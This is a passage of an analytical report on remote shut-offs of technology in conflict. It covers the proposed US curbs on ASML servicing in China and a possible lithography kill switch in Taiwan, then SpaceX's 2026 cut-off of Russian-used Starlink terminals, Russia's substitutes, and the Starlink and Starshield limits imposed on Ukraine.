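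Drafts of the bill have varied in how strictly they limit servicing, though newspapers often describe it as a ban. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, wrote that it would bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), came close to a ban by seeking licence requirements for servicing "with a licensing policy of denial". The version that went before a House committee in April, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), required a licence for servicing without attaching that policy, but a later clause appears to expect officials to presume refusal, as they do for exports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that negotiators had settled on requiring American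 permission instead of an outright ban. If officials refused most applications, Chinese plants would notice little difference from a ban.

The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's approval was the last the Act needed to be included in the defence bill. Congress was due to vote later that month. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was cutting short a trip to Qatar to lobby against the Act in Washington, and that he insisted the Netherlands makes its own export policy. If the Act passes, the Dutch government plans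 to ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Allies would have 150 days to comply, so even a law passed in December might not cut off service until mid-2027. Chinese plants could use that time to stock up on parts. The House committee's text would require officials, before granting allies extra time, to say what they had done to prevent stockpiling of the equipment.

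### What China could do without ASML

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has argued publicly against cutting off service. According to Huxiu, he said that other technicians would soon take over the repairs, and that once China learned to maintain the machines, it would keep that ability even if policy changed. ASML has a financial interest in continuing service. It expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, and Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on immersion sales and service would cost it 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. Fouquet's argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that Bloomberg reported, because if other technicians could keep the machines running, withdrawing ASML's support would not stop an invader for long. Both statements can be true only if the shut-off does more than end support, or if EUV machines are much harder to maintain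 than DUV machines, which they probably are.

ChinaTalk gives some reasons to believe Fouquet. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron recruit service engineers in China for work there, and subcontractors do some of the work. If the foreign companies left, most of these people would stay, and Chinese plants could hire them at higher pay. Parts would be a bigger obstacle. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a replacement, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts made to leaked designs. Huxiu also mentions a market in second-hand machines and refurbished components. Even so, according to ChinaTalk, losing the lithography machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, because China has no equivalent of its own.

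American companies are no longer allowed to service their tools in China's advanced plants, but those plants still produce advanced chips, ChinaTalk notes. The plants must be maintaining the American etching and deposition tools themselves, replacing them with Chinese ones, or finding service elsewhere. This is good evidence that losing a supplier's engineers does not immediately close a plant, but weaker evidence about lithography, where ASML has kept working and Chinese alternatives are furthest behind. Nobody has yet had to keep a large fleet of ASML's machines running for years without its help.

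Keeping the machines running would be easier in Taiwan than in China in some ways and harder in others. TSMC's engineers know EUV machines well and already do some of the routine maintenance, but they would be working for an occupier. In *ASML*, Evertiq doubted that the technicians who run the machines would stay on the island during an invasion. Some might leave or refuse to work, and others might be forced to work. China could send its own engineers, but their experience is with DUV machines, because no Chinese plant has ever had an EUV machine from ASML.

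In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Like Bloomberg's report, this one relied on unnamed sources, and generating the light is still a long way from printing circuits reliably in a factory. If the report is right, China has specialists who could study a captured machine and would learn from every part of it.

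A kill switch would not prevent reverse engineering, as the analyst who questioned the need for one told The Register. A machine that ASML had shut down would still contain the optics, light source and wafer stage that the Shenzhen team needs to copy. Only removing or destroying the hardware would keep those parts from China. The analyst noted that people also talk of booby-trapping the machines, presumably for this reason.

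### Whether a shut-off would deter an invasion

Heise read the disclosure as a warning to China. It may have served as one, but Bloomberg's account suggests that ASML's answer was meant for Dutch and American officials. The Americans were worried, the Dutch government asked ASML about the danger, and ASML reassured it. The story doesn't show that any of them meant Beijing to hear the answer, although at least some of the people who talked to reporters must have known that it would.

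A warning of this kind adds little deterrence if the invader already expects the plants to stop soon after capture. Suppose Chinese planners think captured machines would run usefully for T months without ASML, and that the shut-off has a probability p of working and staying in force. They would then expect to lose p × T months of production to the shut-off on average. If p is 50% and they believe Liu and put T at one month, they would expect to lose about two weeks. If they put T at twelve months, they would expect to lose six months.

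A disclosed shut-off would therefore matter most to planners who are confident they could run the plants without ASML. But planners with that much faith in their engineers would also expect them to get around the lock, so they would assign p a low value. The shut-off could still have some deterrent effect if, for example, Chinese engineers could maintain the machines but could not undo changes to their software. No public evidence shows whether this is the case.

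This calculation matters only if the plants are a reason to invade. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC's success, and its leaders might accept losing the plants. They might even see an advantage in it. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary at the time of the Bloomberg report, said that a Chinese takeover of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating" for her country's chip supply, The Next Web reported. Shutting down the machines would deny China their output but would not restore supplies to anyone else.

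The threat to disable ASML's machines remotely can deter China only if China knows about it, but that knowledge also allows China to prepare by planning to isolate the machines early, recruiting people who know ASML's software or hoarding parts. Demonstrating a shutdown would make the threat more credible, but it would also show Chinese engineers something about how the shutdown works.

TSMC and its customers would have their own reason to want a reversible shut-off, because they would need the machines back if the invasion failed, and ASML could not quickly replace a whole fleet. In the uncertain first hour of an invasion, it is also easier to order a reversible shut-off than to order the machines blown up, which makes the threat more believable. But a reversible shut-off leaves the machines intact for Chinese engineers to unlock if the invasion succeeds.

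## Starlink terminals used by Russian forces

In early February 2026, Russian soldiers along most of the front in Ukraine lost their internet connection within a few hours. They had been using Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, through terminals that SpaceX had never sold to Russia. The terminals still worked, but SpaceX's network no longer accepted them. Ukraine's defence minister announced the cut-off and Russian military bloggers complained about it, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the lock on the Melitopol harvesters. It is harder to tell how much the cut-off hurt the Russian army, or for how long.

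### How SpaceX decides who gets service

Starlink's satellites orbit about 550 kilometres up and pass traffic between customers' flat antennas, called terminals, and ground stations wired to the internet. A customer opens an account, pays for a plan and links a terminal to it. Each terminal has a kit number on its box and another identifier in its software, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Countering russian drones*. When switched on, the terminal works out its position from navigation satellites, finds a Starlink satellite overhead and identifies itself to the network. SpaceX's computers check that the account is valid and that the plan covers the terminal's location. If so, the network gives the terminal a share of a radio beam that covers a patch of ground roughly 20 kilometres across. Each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the network must keep passing the terminal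 from one satellite to the next, and it can stop doing so at any moment.

SpaceX can therefore refuse service to a single terminal because it knows the terminal's identity, or to a whole area because it knows where each terminal is. It can also refuse service to any terminal moving too fast, since it can calculate speed from two positions and the time between them. All three methods withhold service instead of locking the terminal, so the holder cannot get around them by unlocking it. In 2022 Lennert Wouters, a Belgian security researcher, took full control of a terminal's software with a home-made circuit board that cost about $25, but that gave him no control over the network.

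Governments license satellite internet country by country, and SpaceX uses a terminal's location to block service in some countries, though not always strictly. Roaming plans let customers take a terminal abroad, and in April 2024 SpaceX warned people using these plans in unlicensed countries, including Sudan, that it would end their service within weeks. Aid groups objected that much of Sudan had no other connection, and terminals there kept working after the deadline.

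SpaceX did disable terminals in Myanmar, where Starlink also has no licence. Criminal gangs near the Thai border run guarded compounds in which workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. Thailand cut power and internet links to the area in early 2025, and Starlink antennas multiplied on the compounds' roofs. That October Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, said SpaceX had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. A terminal's location indicated fairly well who was using it, because the compounds stay in one place and SpaceX had no licensed customers nearby.

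### How Russian units obtained terminals

SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, and said in February 2024 that it does not sell or ship terminals there (The Star, *Musk says steps to stop Russia from using Starlink*, 2026). Reports that Russian troops were using Starlink in occupied Ukraine appeared the same year. Intermediaries imported terminals through third countries and registered them to front men, according to the journalist Maria Kolomychenko (*How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Some of the buyers were shell companies in the United Arab Emirates, according to Euromaidan Press (*Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*). The Washington Times (2026) put the number of terminals in Russian hands in the thousands, but nobody has published an exact count.

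To SpaceX, a Russian-operated terminal with a foreign account looked like any foreign customer's terminal roaming in Ukraine, and so did many Ukrainian terminals. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by the autumn of 2025, but only half had come through official channels. Soldiers and volunteers had bought many of the others privately. If two terminals with foreign accounts were a few kilometres apart, SpaceX's own records could not show which army each belonged to.

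A geofence could not separate Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones either, since a single beam could cover both armies' trenches. Fortune (2023) reported that geofencing had already disrupted Ukrainian troops near Kherson in October 2022, when they advanced so quickly that they entered areas where Starlink had blocked service to keep Russians from using it, and their terminals stopped working.

Russian units mostly used Starlink as ordinary internet, to talk to headquarters, pass on target coordinates and watch video from reconnaissance drones. Toward the end of 2025 they also began mounting terminals on attack drones in large numbers. *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, documents this change. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, normally has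 a range of about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, its pilots could steer it by live video against lorries on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. From 15 January Russian forces also put terminals on the larger BM-35, which reached Kyiv on 26 January. Conventional jamming did little against either drone. Developers also added explosives to destroy the terminal if Ukrainian forces brought the drone down, which would have kept its identification number from Ukraine and SpaceX.

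### The cut-off of early 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's new defence minister (not the mayor of Melitopol mentioned earlier), asked SpaceX for help in late January. Accounts differ on what prompted him. UNN's *Musk blocked Starlink terminals for Russian troops* cites a drone attack aimed at the President's Office in Kyiv. The trade blog DroneXL cites a strike on a passenger train on 27 January that killed at least five people, but also says Fedorov contacted SpaceX the day before the strike. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" whom Fedorov had just made an adviser, thought the drones that hit the train had more likely relayed signals to one another than used Starlink.

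| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Beskrestnov reports that Russia is probably using Starlink on Shahed long-range attack drones |
| 29 January | Fedorov announces that he has contacted SpaceX |
| About 31 January | SpaceX limits the speed at which terminals in Ukraine will work |
| 1 February | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, posts that the steps seem to have worked; Fedorov says an allowlist is next |
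| 2 February | Fedorov announces a government resolution creating the allowlist |
| 3 February, 23:59 | Ukraine closes the first batch of registrations |
| 4 February, evening | Russian terminals begin to fail along almost the whole front |
| 5 February | Fedorov confirms that the allowlist is working and that Russian terminals are blocked |

Reports date the cut-off between 1 and 5 February, mainly because SpaceX acted in two steps. The Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February, but by then SpaceX had only imposed a speed limit. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), published by OSW, a Polish government-funded research centre, gives 5 February, when Ukraine confirmed the second step. An officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press that the trouble began on the evening of 4 February, and a Russian channel also reported terminals failing "yesterday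 evening", so the loss of service began on the 4th. The Washington Times dates Musk's post to Monday 2 February, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk says measures against Russia's use of Starlink appear to have worked* (2026) reported it before noon on Sunday the 1st.

The speed limit came first because it did not require SpaceX to know who owned a terminal. Users noticed it a day before Beskrestnov confirmed it, and he called it a temporary emergency measure, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. Kolomychenko gives the threshold as 90 kilometres an hour, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine responds to Russia's Starlink use* gives 75. Either limit would cut off a BM-35 drone, which flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, but a slower drone or a terminal in a dugout could stay under it. The limit also applied to Ukrainian drones and vehicles.

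To disable Russian-held terminals on the ground, Ukraine had to tell SpaceX which terminals to keep active. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, Fedorov called an allowlist the only technical solution. Military units submitted their terminal numbers through Delta, the armed forces' secure online platform. Businesses were to use Diia, the government's public-services portal, and civilians had to visit a service centre with an identity document and a tax number. Anyone with more than one terminal had to bring them all, which inconvenienced families but made it harder for a Ukrainian to register a terminal that Russian forces were holding.

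### What happened at the front

Beskrestnov wrote on 5 February that the Russians had suffered a "catastrophe", that command of their troops had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. An unnamed source in Ukraine's General Staff told the news agency Interfax-Ukraine only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Both were on the Ukrainian side, which had asked for the cut-off. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, said that confused Russian units had killed 12 of their own men. TWZ reported in *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* that it could not verify this claim.

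The Russian complaints are better evidence that the loss was serious. The channel Two Majors described a "massive failure of terminals" and admitted that the army had relied on "grey Starlinks" because it had nothing else as easy to use. Another channel, Colonelcassad, wrote that no alternative matched Starlink's quality. These writers support the war and did not want to flatter Ukraine, though some had long wanted the defence ministry to buy better radios and could use the crisis to press their case.

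Soldiers facing the Russians gave mixed accounts. The Azov officer told Euromaidan Press that terminals had turned into "bricks" and that drone crews had suffered most, but that the Russians were still flying. Valentyn Prokopchenko of the Khartia Brigade saw less coordination in Russian actions and "nothing substantial as of now". A deputy battalion commander near Lyman told The Kyiv Independent (*'Don't believe in fairy tales'*) that Russian drone pilots now had to pass information by radio, where he could intercept it. A count of assaults would not reflect this exposure to interception.

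The Institute for the Study of War collected some signs of an effect on drones. A Ukrainian brigade spokesperson in the Zaporizhzhia region reported fewer assaults and drone strikes. Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, kept publishing videos of its strikes but stopped giving their locations after 4 February. The Institute takes this as a sign that the unit was reaching fewer distant targets, but Rubikon could also have withheld the locations for security reasons. On 17 February a Ukrainian military spokesman said that drone strikes in Zaporizhzhia had fallen while glide-bomb strikes had increased, so the Russians had partly switched weapons.

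Russian attacks generally continued. In the same week, OSW recorded Russian gains toward Sloviansk and the capture of Shakhove. The Kyiv Independent points out that assaults by small, scattered groups of infantry do not need much internet. Many Russian drones are also steered through a fibre-optic cable tens of kilometres long. In some places, Starlink mattered more to defence than to attack. Trench Art's *Sound of Silence* argues that an army holding its line mainly with drones may have too few infantry to hold it when the drones cannot fly.

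Ukraine attacked in eastern Zaporizhzhia on 8 and 9 February and regained ground in the south-east over the following weeks. *Ukraine battles the Russian satellite menace*, published by the American policy institute CEPA, calls the loss of Starlink one factor in Russia's setbacks there. Nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors. Ukraine may have already planned the attack, or it may have attacked because Russian communications were down, in which case the cut-off partly explains the gains.

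Russia also damaged its own communications. On 10 February Roskomnadzor, its internet censor, began slowing Telegram, the messaging app many Russian units used to send coordinates, share drone video and warn of air attacks. Kolomychenko reports that pro-war bloggers accused Moscow of shooting itself in the foot. The authorities later agreed to delay the slowdown in the war zone. The slowdown began too late to explain the failures of 4 and 5 February or the General Staff source's claim of fewer attacks, which bne IntelliNews published on 8 February. Reports from mid-February could reflect either the Telegram slowdown or the Starlink failures, and a soldier whose messages would not send might not have known which was the cause.

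### Attempts to get back on the network

Russian units first tried to get their terminals approved by looking for Ukrainian citizens who would register them, and Telegram bots offered remote activation. Ukrainian forces posed as helpers and tricked some units into revealing their positions and others into sending money. By 13 February one Russian blogger was telling readers there was "simply no way of activating them".

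Ruslan Leviev, who founded the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, suggested to Kolomychenko that soldiers might change their terminals' serial numbers. They would probably also need the secret keys from an approved terminal, because each terminal has to prove its identity to the network electronically. Capturing an approved terminal would be simpler, but it would work only until Ukraine reported the loss.

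Some terminals may have evaded the cut-off, but a few working terminals would not have replaced the thousands that the army had used. None of the Ukrainian intelligence statements from the following autumn describe Russian units returning to Starlink in large numbers, and ten months after the cut-off the Russians were still working on replacements.

### Radio bridges and distant satellites

Russian forces were already using the nearest substitutes for Starlink. Troops in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk had mobile phone networks, and units set up Wi-Fi bridges, pairs of directional antennas that connect two points wirelessly. They also laid more fibre-optic cable. Anton Zemlyanyi, a Ukrainian security analyst, told Euromaidan Press that these links were more vulnerable because shells, drones or bad weather can break cables and damage equipment. The links also take time to set up, which slows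 a unit that needs to move.

On 9 February, five days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. The terminals need dishes 60 to 120 centimetres across, according to United24 Media's *Russia turns to homegrown satellite systems after Starlink access cut*. Dishes that size are difficult to hide and impractical on small drones. Euromaidan Press' *It's ass*, titled after one soldier's verdict, reports that Ukrainian intelligence released what it said were intercepted calls in which soldiers complained about terminals from Gazprom Space Systems, which runs Yamal.

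These satellites are also much farther away. They sit in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth and appears to stand still. To steer a drone by video, the picture has to travel up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's command has to go up and down again. At the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, this takes at least

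4 × 35,800 / 300,000 ≈ 0.48 seconds.

Steering a drone by video over a satellite link takes four signal trips, two to carry the picture to the operator and two to carry the command back. Through a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres up, those trips take nearly half a second, during which a BM-35 drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 20 metres. Through a Starlink satellite 550 kilometres up, they take less than a hundredth of a second, and the drone moves about 30 centimetres. Real delays are longer in both cases, but the difference explains why a geostationary satellite may be good enough for sending orders but poor for steering a drone into a moving lorry.

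For drones, Russia relied more on mesh networks, in which each aircraft passes signals to the next until they reach the pilot. This lets operators control a group of Shahed drones far beyond the range of a single radio. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Russia would have to fly many drones with mesh modems at once to match Starlink's capabilities, and that it did not fit the modems to every type of drone. Russian drones could also connect through Ukrainian SIM cards. Developers tested a high-altitude communications platform called Barrage-1, and others proposed using hot-air balloons as phone masts.

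Kolomychenko argued on 23 February that Russian troops could replace both Starlink and Telegram. They still had military radios and fixed lines, so she expected inconvenience and inefficiency but not the collapse of command. She was right that command would survive, and the fighting of the following months contradicts Beskrestnov's first announcement. But she also showed why good substitutes were scarce. Russia had spent hundreds of billions of roubles on a digital command system that still did not fully work, and its older Gonets satellites could carry only short text messages. An army can lose battles because of slow communications, weaker coordination and poor drone video, even if its command survives.

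### How far Russia had recovered by autumn

The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade told the BBC in February that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need at least that long to recreate some of January's long-range strikes. Russia's main hope for a replacement was Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites built by the Russian company Bureau 1440, which launched 16 satellites in March and another 16 in July. In Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence says Russian forces used Rassvet satellites for "several hours"*, an official from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, says the agency had recorded Russian forces using the network for "several hours" in total before the end of July. The six-month estimates were roughly right about when Russia would first use a replacement, but it did not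 yet have one of similar quality.

Most of what is known about Rassvet's military use comes from HUR, which has an interest both in calling Russian technology poor and in alarming the allies whose help it wants. In August its deputy chief, Vadym Skibitskyi, described the use as fragmented, with a connection only while satellites passed overhead, according to Janes. By late November, 30 of the 32 satellites were working, but none of their passes over Ukraine gave more than 40 minutes of coverage, Rannou (2026) reported in *Russia developing new satellite communications system for military use, HUR says*.

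A ring of 16 satellites following one another along the same orbit serves Ukraine until the Earth's rotation carries the country out from under it. The country passes under the other side of the ring about half a day later, so one ring gives two periods of coverage a day, and two rings could give four. Even four periods of 40 minutes would total only two hours and 40 minutes a day, which is too little for a headquarters to run a front line. Drone attacks could still use these periods, because planners can choose when to launch. A BM-35 travels about 100 kilometres in 40 minutes, so it could fly most of its route on autopilot and connect to its pilot for the final approach.

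The satellites had trouble reaching their intended height of about 870 kilometres. CEPA cites an Institute for the Study of War estimate that roughly 12 of the first 16 reached a proper orbit, but *Russia's Starlink rival falls short* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that HUR later said none of the 30 had. The institute and HUR may have defined the planned orbit differently. A satellite that is too low can still carry traffic, but it covers less ground and falls back to Earth sooner.

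On 3 December, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that satellite equipment had been found in a Molniya drone, which HUR presented as evidence that the military was using Rassvet. A day later, Vivdych (2026) reported another launch in *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*. Beskrestnov had said Ukraine had six months to develop ways of jamming the network. HUR expects Rassvet and a second planned system, Innosat, to support around 22,000 terminals in total, probably more than the number of Starlink terminals Russia lost, and SpaceX would be unable to disable the new terminals.

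Russian communications had recovered unevenly by autumn 2026. Headquarters and fixed positions had regained usable links, probably within weeks, but these were slower and less convenient than Starlink. Russia could also steer some long-range drones by mesh network, and by Rassvet when its satellites were overhead. It had no terminal with a round-the-clock connection that a small unit could carry to the front or fit to a cheap drone. No public data compare Russian traffic or strike accuracy before and after the cut-off, so this assessment is based on what the substitutes can do and on reports from people aligned with one side in the war.

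### The cost to Ukrainian users, and the long delay

The allowlist also cut off Ukrainian terminals that had not been registered in time, including some used by the military. Fedorov announced the resolution on Monday morning, and registrations for the first batch closed at midnight on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, hours before the outage began, he was still urging commanders to send in their terminal numbers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov calls on commanders to verify their Starlink terminals* (2026).

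The Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* said that later applicants waited up to 48 hours and could not check whether their terminal was on the list. Russian strikes had left many service centres on backup power, with queues from early morning, and the promised registration page for businesses had not opened. Komersant Ukrainian's *War and satellite internet* reported that the government had added post offices by 17 February. OSW, citing Beskrestnov, who was in charge of the scheme, judged that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time and that the army had no serious problems. No figures for failed connections are available to test this.

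This disruption may help explain why nobody introduced an allowlist earlier. SpaceX's policy in 2024 was to investigate reports of unauthorised use and deactivate a terminal once it had confirmed them. That meant finding Russian terminals one at a time, and the Russians could replace each one for a few hundred dollars. In May 2024 a Pentagon official, John Plumb, told Bloomberg that the United States, Ukraine and SpaceX had successfully countered Russian use, though he expected Russia to keep trying. Less than two years later Russia had thousands of terminals. An allowlist removed the need to find Russian terminals, but Ukraine had to identify its own, including tens of thousands that soldiers and volunteers had brought in unofficially, and risk cutting off its own troops.

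Ukraine nonetheless assembled the first list within days, mostly through a military platform it already had, so technical difficulty cannot explain a delay of about two years. The drones probably prompted the cut-off. Ukraine could tolerate Russian soldiers using Starlink in dugouts as one of many enemy advantages, but once pilots could steer drones over Kyiv by live video, stopping them was worth disrupting Ukrainian users. SpaceX was also under growing public pressure, including from Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, who said "Better late than never" when the cut-off came.

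Neither SpaceX nor Ukraine has fully explained the timing. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) asked why SpaceX had waited so long, but the company's motives are still unknown. It may have been reluctant to block paying customers without a list from a government, or willing to ignore the problem until it became embarrassing. Fedorov's arrival at the defence ministry in January probably helped, because he had dealt with Musk over Starlink since the first days of the invasion.

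## Starlink and Starshield limits placed on Ukraine

SpaceX's network has also been unavailable to Ukrainians at times, even though the American government has armed Ukraine since the invasion began and allied governments have paid for many of Ukraine's terminals. In 2022 the service did not cover Crimea and reportedly went out over part of the Kherson region. From October 2026 it disconnected Ukrainian drones that flew too fast. Each of these was a case of service denial. Most of the dispute since has been over who ordered the restrictions and, in some cases, whether anyone did.

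### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent drone boats full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats relied on Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and drifted ashore. The public learned of this a year later from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*. The book's first version said that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

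Musk replied on X that SpaceX had not deactivated anything because it had never activated coverage in those areas. He said he had refused Ukraine's emergency request for coverage as far as Sevastopol because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then said he had been wrong to believe that Musk set the policy on the night of the attack. Musk now said that the policy was older, that the Ukrainians had not known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it. Isaacson based both versions on his conversations with Musk, so the correction depends on the accuracy of Musk's account.

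Cutting off a working service in the middle of an attack is more drastic than declining to extend one, so the difference matters for judging Musk. The effect on the boats was the same either way. SpaceX had drawn a boundary and, by Musk's own account, had not told the boats' operators about it.

Musk later also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. The United States imposed those sanctions in 2014 to punish Russia for annexing the peninsula, but they also helped to keep Ukraine offline there. Despite the gap in coverage, Ukrainian drone boats attacked the fleet at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022.

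The Kherson episode is more serious because SpaceX is said to have switched off a service that troops were using. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered the cut in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) cites three people familiar with the order, who said he told a senior engineer to deactivate coverage in the area. At least 100 terminals went dark on the company's internal map. Units lost contact, drones stopped sending video, and artillery crews could not correct their fire. The sources attributed the order to Musk's fear, shared by some American officials, that Russia would answer a rapid Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons.

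A Ukrainian military source blamed the outage for the failure to encircle Russian troops near the town of Beryslav. This is only one source's explanation of a complicated battle, and Ukraine still took Beryslav and Kherson that November. SpaceX told Reuters that the agency's report was inaccurate but did not say how. Musk had denied similar allegations before. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* quotes his March 2025 promise that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals". The Reuters report is better sourced than the Melitopol story, which relied on one source, but its three sources are all unnamed, and it is unclear how long coverage stayed off.

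Soldiers at the front would have found it hard to distinguish the cut Reuters described from the geofence that disabled Ukrainian troops' terminals as they advanced near Kherson that October.

### How Starshield was meant to settle the matter

In February 2023, SpaceX acknowledged limiting Ukraine's use of Starlink. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told a conference in Washington that SpaceX had never intended Starlink to be used as a weapon. She did not object to soldiers using it to communicate, but Ukraine had also put it on drones, which she said no agreement covered. She said SpaceX could limit this use and had done so, but would not say how.

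SpaceX was deciding which of Ukraine's military operations would have a connection. Isaacson describes an alternative in which SpaceX sold or licensed Starshield satellites and services to American government agencies, which would then decide how Ukraine and others could use them. Ukraine's drone pilots came to depend on Starshield. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications and data, and Starshield to steer interceptor drones and to strike targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

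### The speed limit of October to December 2026

Moving Starshield terminals began to lose their connection overnight into 14 October 2026, and nobody had warned the Ukrainian armed forces. *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites early reports that this happened at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and unit. A pilot in one Ukrainian corps saw the link drop for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 km/h. By that evening, Ukraine's defence ministry reported a partial recovery, with terminals working at up to about 160 km/h, according to *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua.

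Georgy Trishkin, a commentator on spaceflight, said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that the commercial Starlink service had already stopped working in 2025 on drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour, while Starshield, the military service, had kept working above that speed until 13 October.

On 24 October President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that both services were again running at the speeds Ukraine needed, and he thanked Congress, the State Department and President Trump. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), published the same day, also reports Serhii Beskrestnov, by then Zelensky's adviser on defence technology, as saying that SpaceX had fixed the outages but left the ceiling in place. He may have been speaking before the change, but if not, the recovery was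 only partial.

The limits returned within about two weeks. On 13 November, Zelensky told journalists that they had been in force for five days (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*). The speed limit was again 161 kilometres an hour, and it applied along the whole front line as well as over occupied territory, according to ForUA's *Обмеження в роботі Starshield* (2026). By 27 November, Zelensky said service was normal in government-held territory and limited only over occupied territory, according to h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026).

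Ukraine and the United States still disagreed about the state of Starlink service in early December. In Brussels on 2 December, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said he had checked Starlink the evening before and that it was working as intended. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that the speed limits remained. h.ua's *США й Україна розійшлися в оцінці роботи Starlink* (2026) reports both statements, which may both be true, because Starlink could be working as intended while enforcing a speed limit. On 6 December, Lenta.ru's *Доступ украинских военных к Starshield остался ограниченным* (2026), relaying the Russian state agency TASS, quoted Zelensky telling the American channel Newsmax that Ukraine was weak with "the limits there are now". By then the second limit had lasted about four weeks, compared with ten days for the first, if service did fully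 return after it.

### What a ceiling of 161 kilometres an hour does to a drone

Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 kilometres an hour. An interceptor limited to 161 can't catch one that has passed it, so it has to get in front. If a crew learns that a jet drone is 40 kilometres away and will fly past to one side, the drone will draw level with them in six minutes. The interceptor can fly 16 kilometres in that time, so it can reach the drone's path only if the drone will pass within that distance. Cook reports that the limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. At twice the speed, the interceptor could fly 32 kilometres in the same six minutes, so under the limit Ukraine would need roughly twice as many crews to guard the same width of sky.

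The pilot steers the interceptor by live video, which cuts out when the interceptor goes above the ceiling and loses its link. If the link is down for 10 to 20 seconds, a target moving at 400 kilometres an hour travels 1.1 to 2.2 kilometres. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* includes Ukrainian reports that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell.

Although the limit applied only to occupied territory, it still hampered Ukraine's air defence. According to Hourani, Ukraine usually engages attack drones there, before they reach the towns and power stations they are aimed at. Defenders lose seven and a half minutes for every 50 kilometres of airspace that interceptors cannot use. Zelensky said that crews were often catching jet drones too late to save their targets, and ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses*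 (2026) reports that he feared for the power grid as winter approached.

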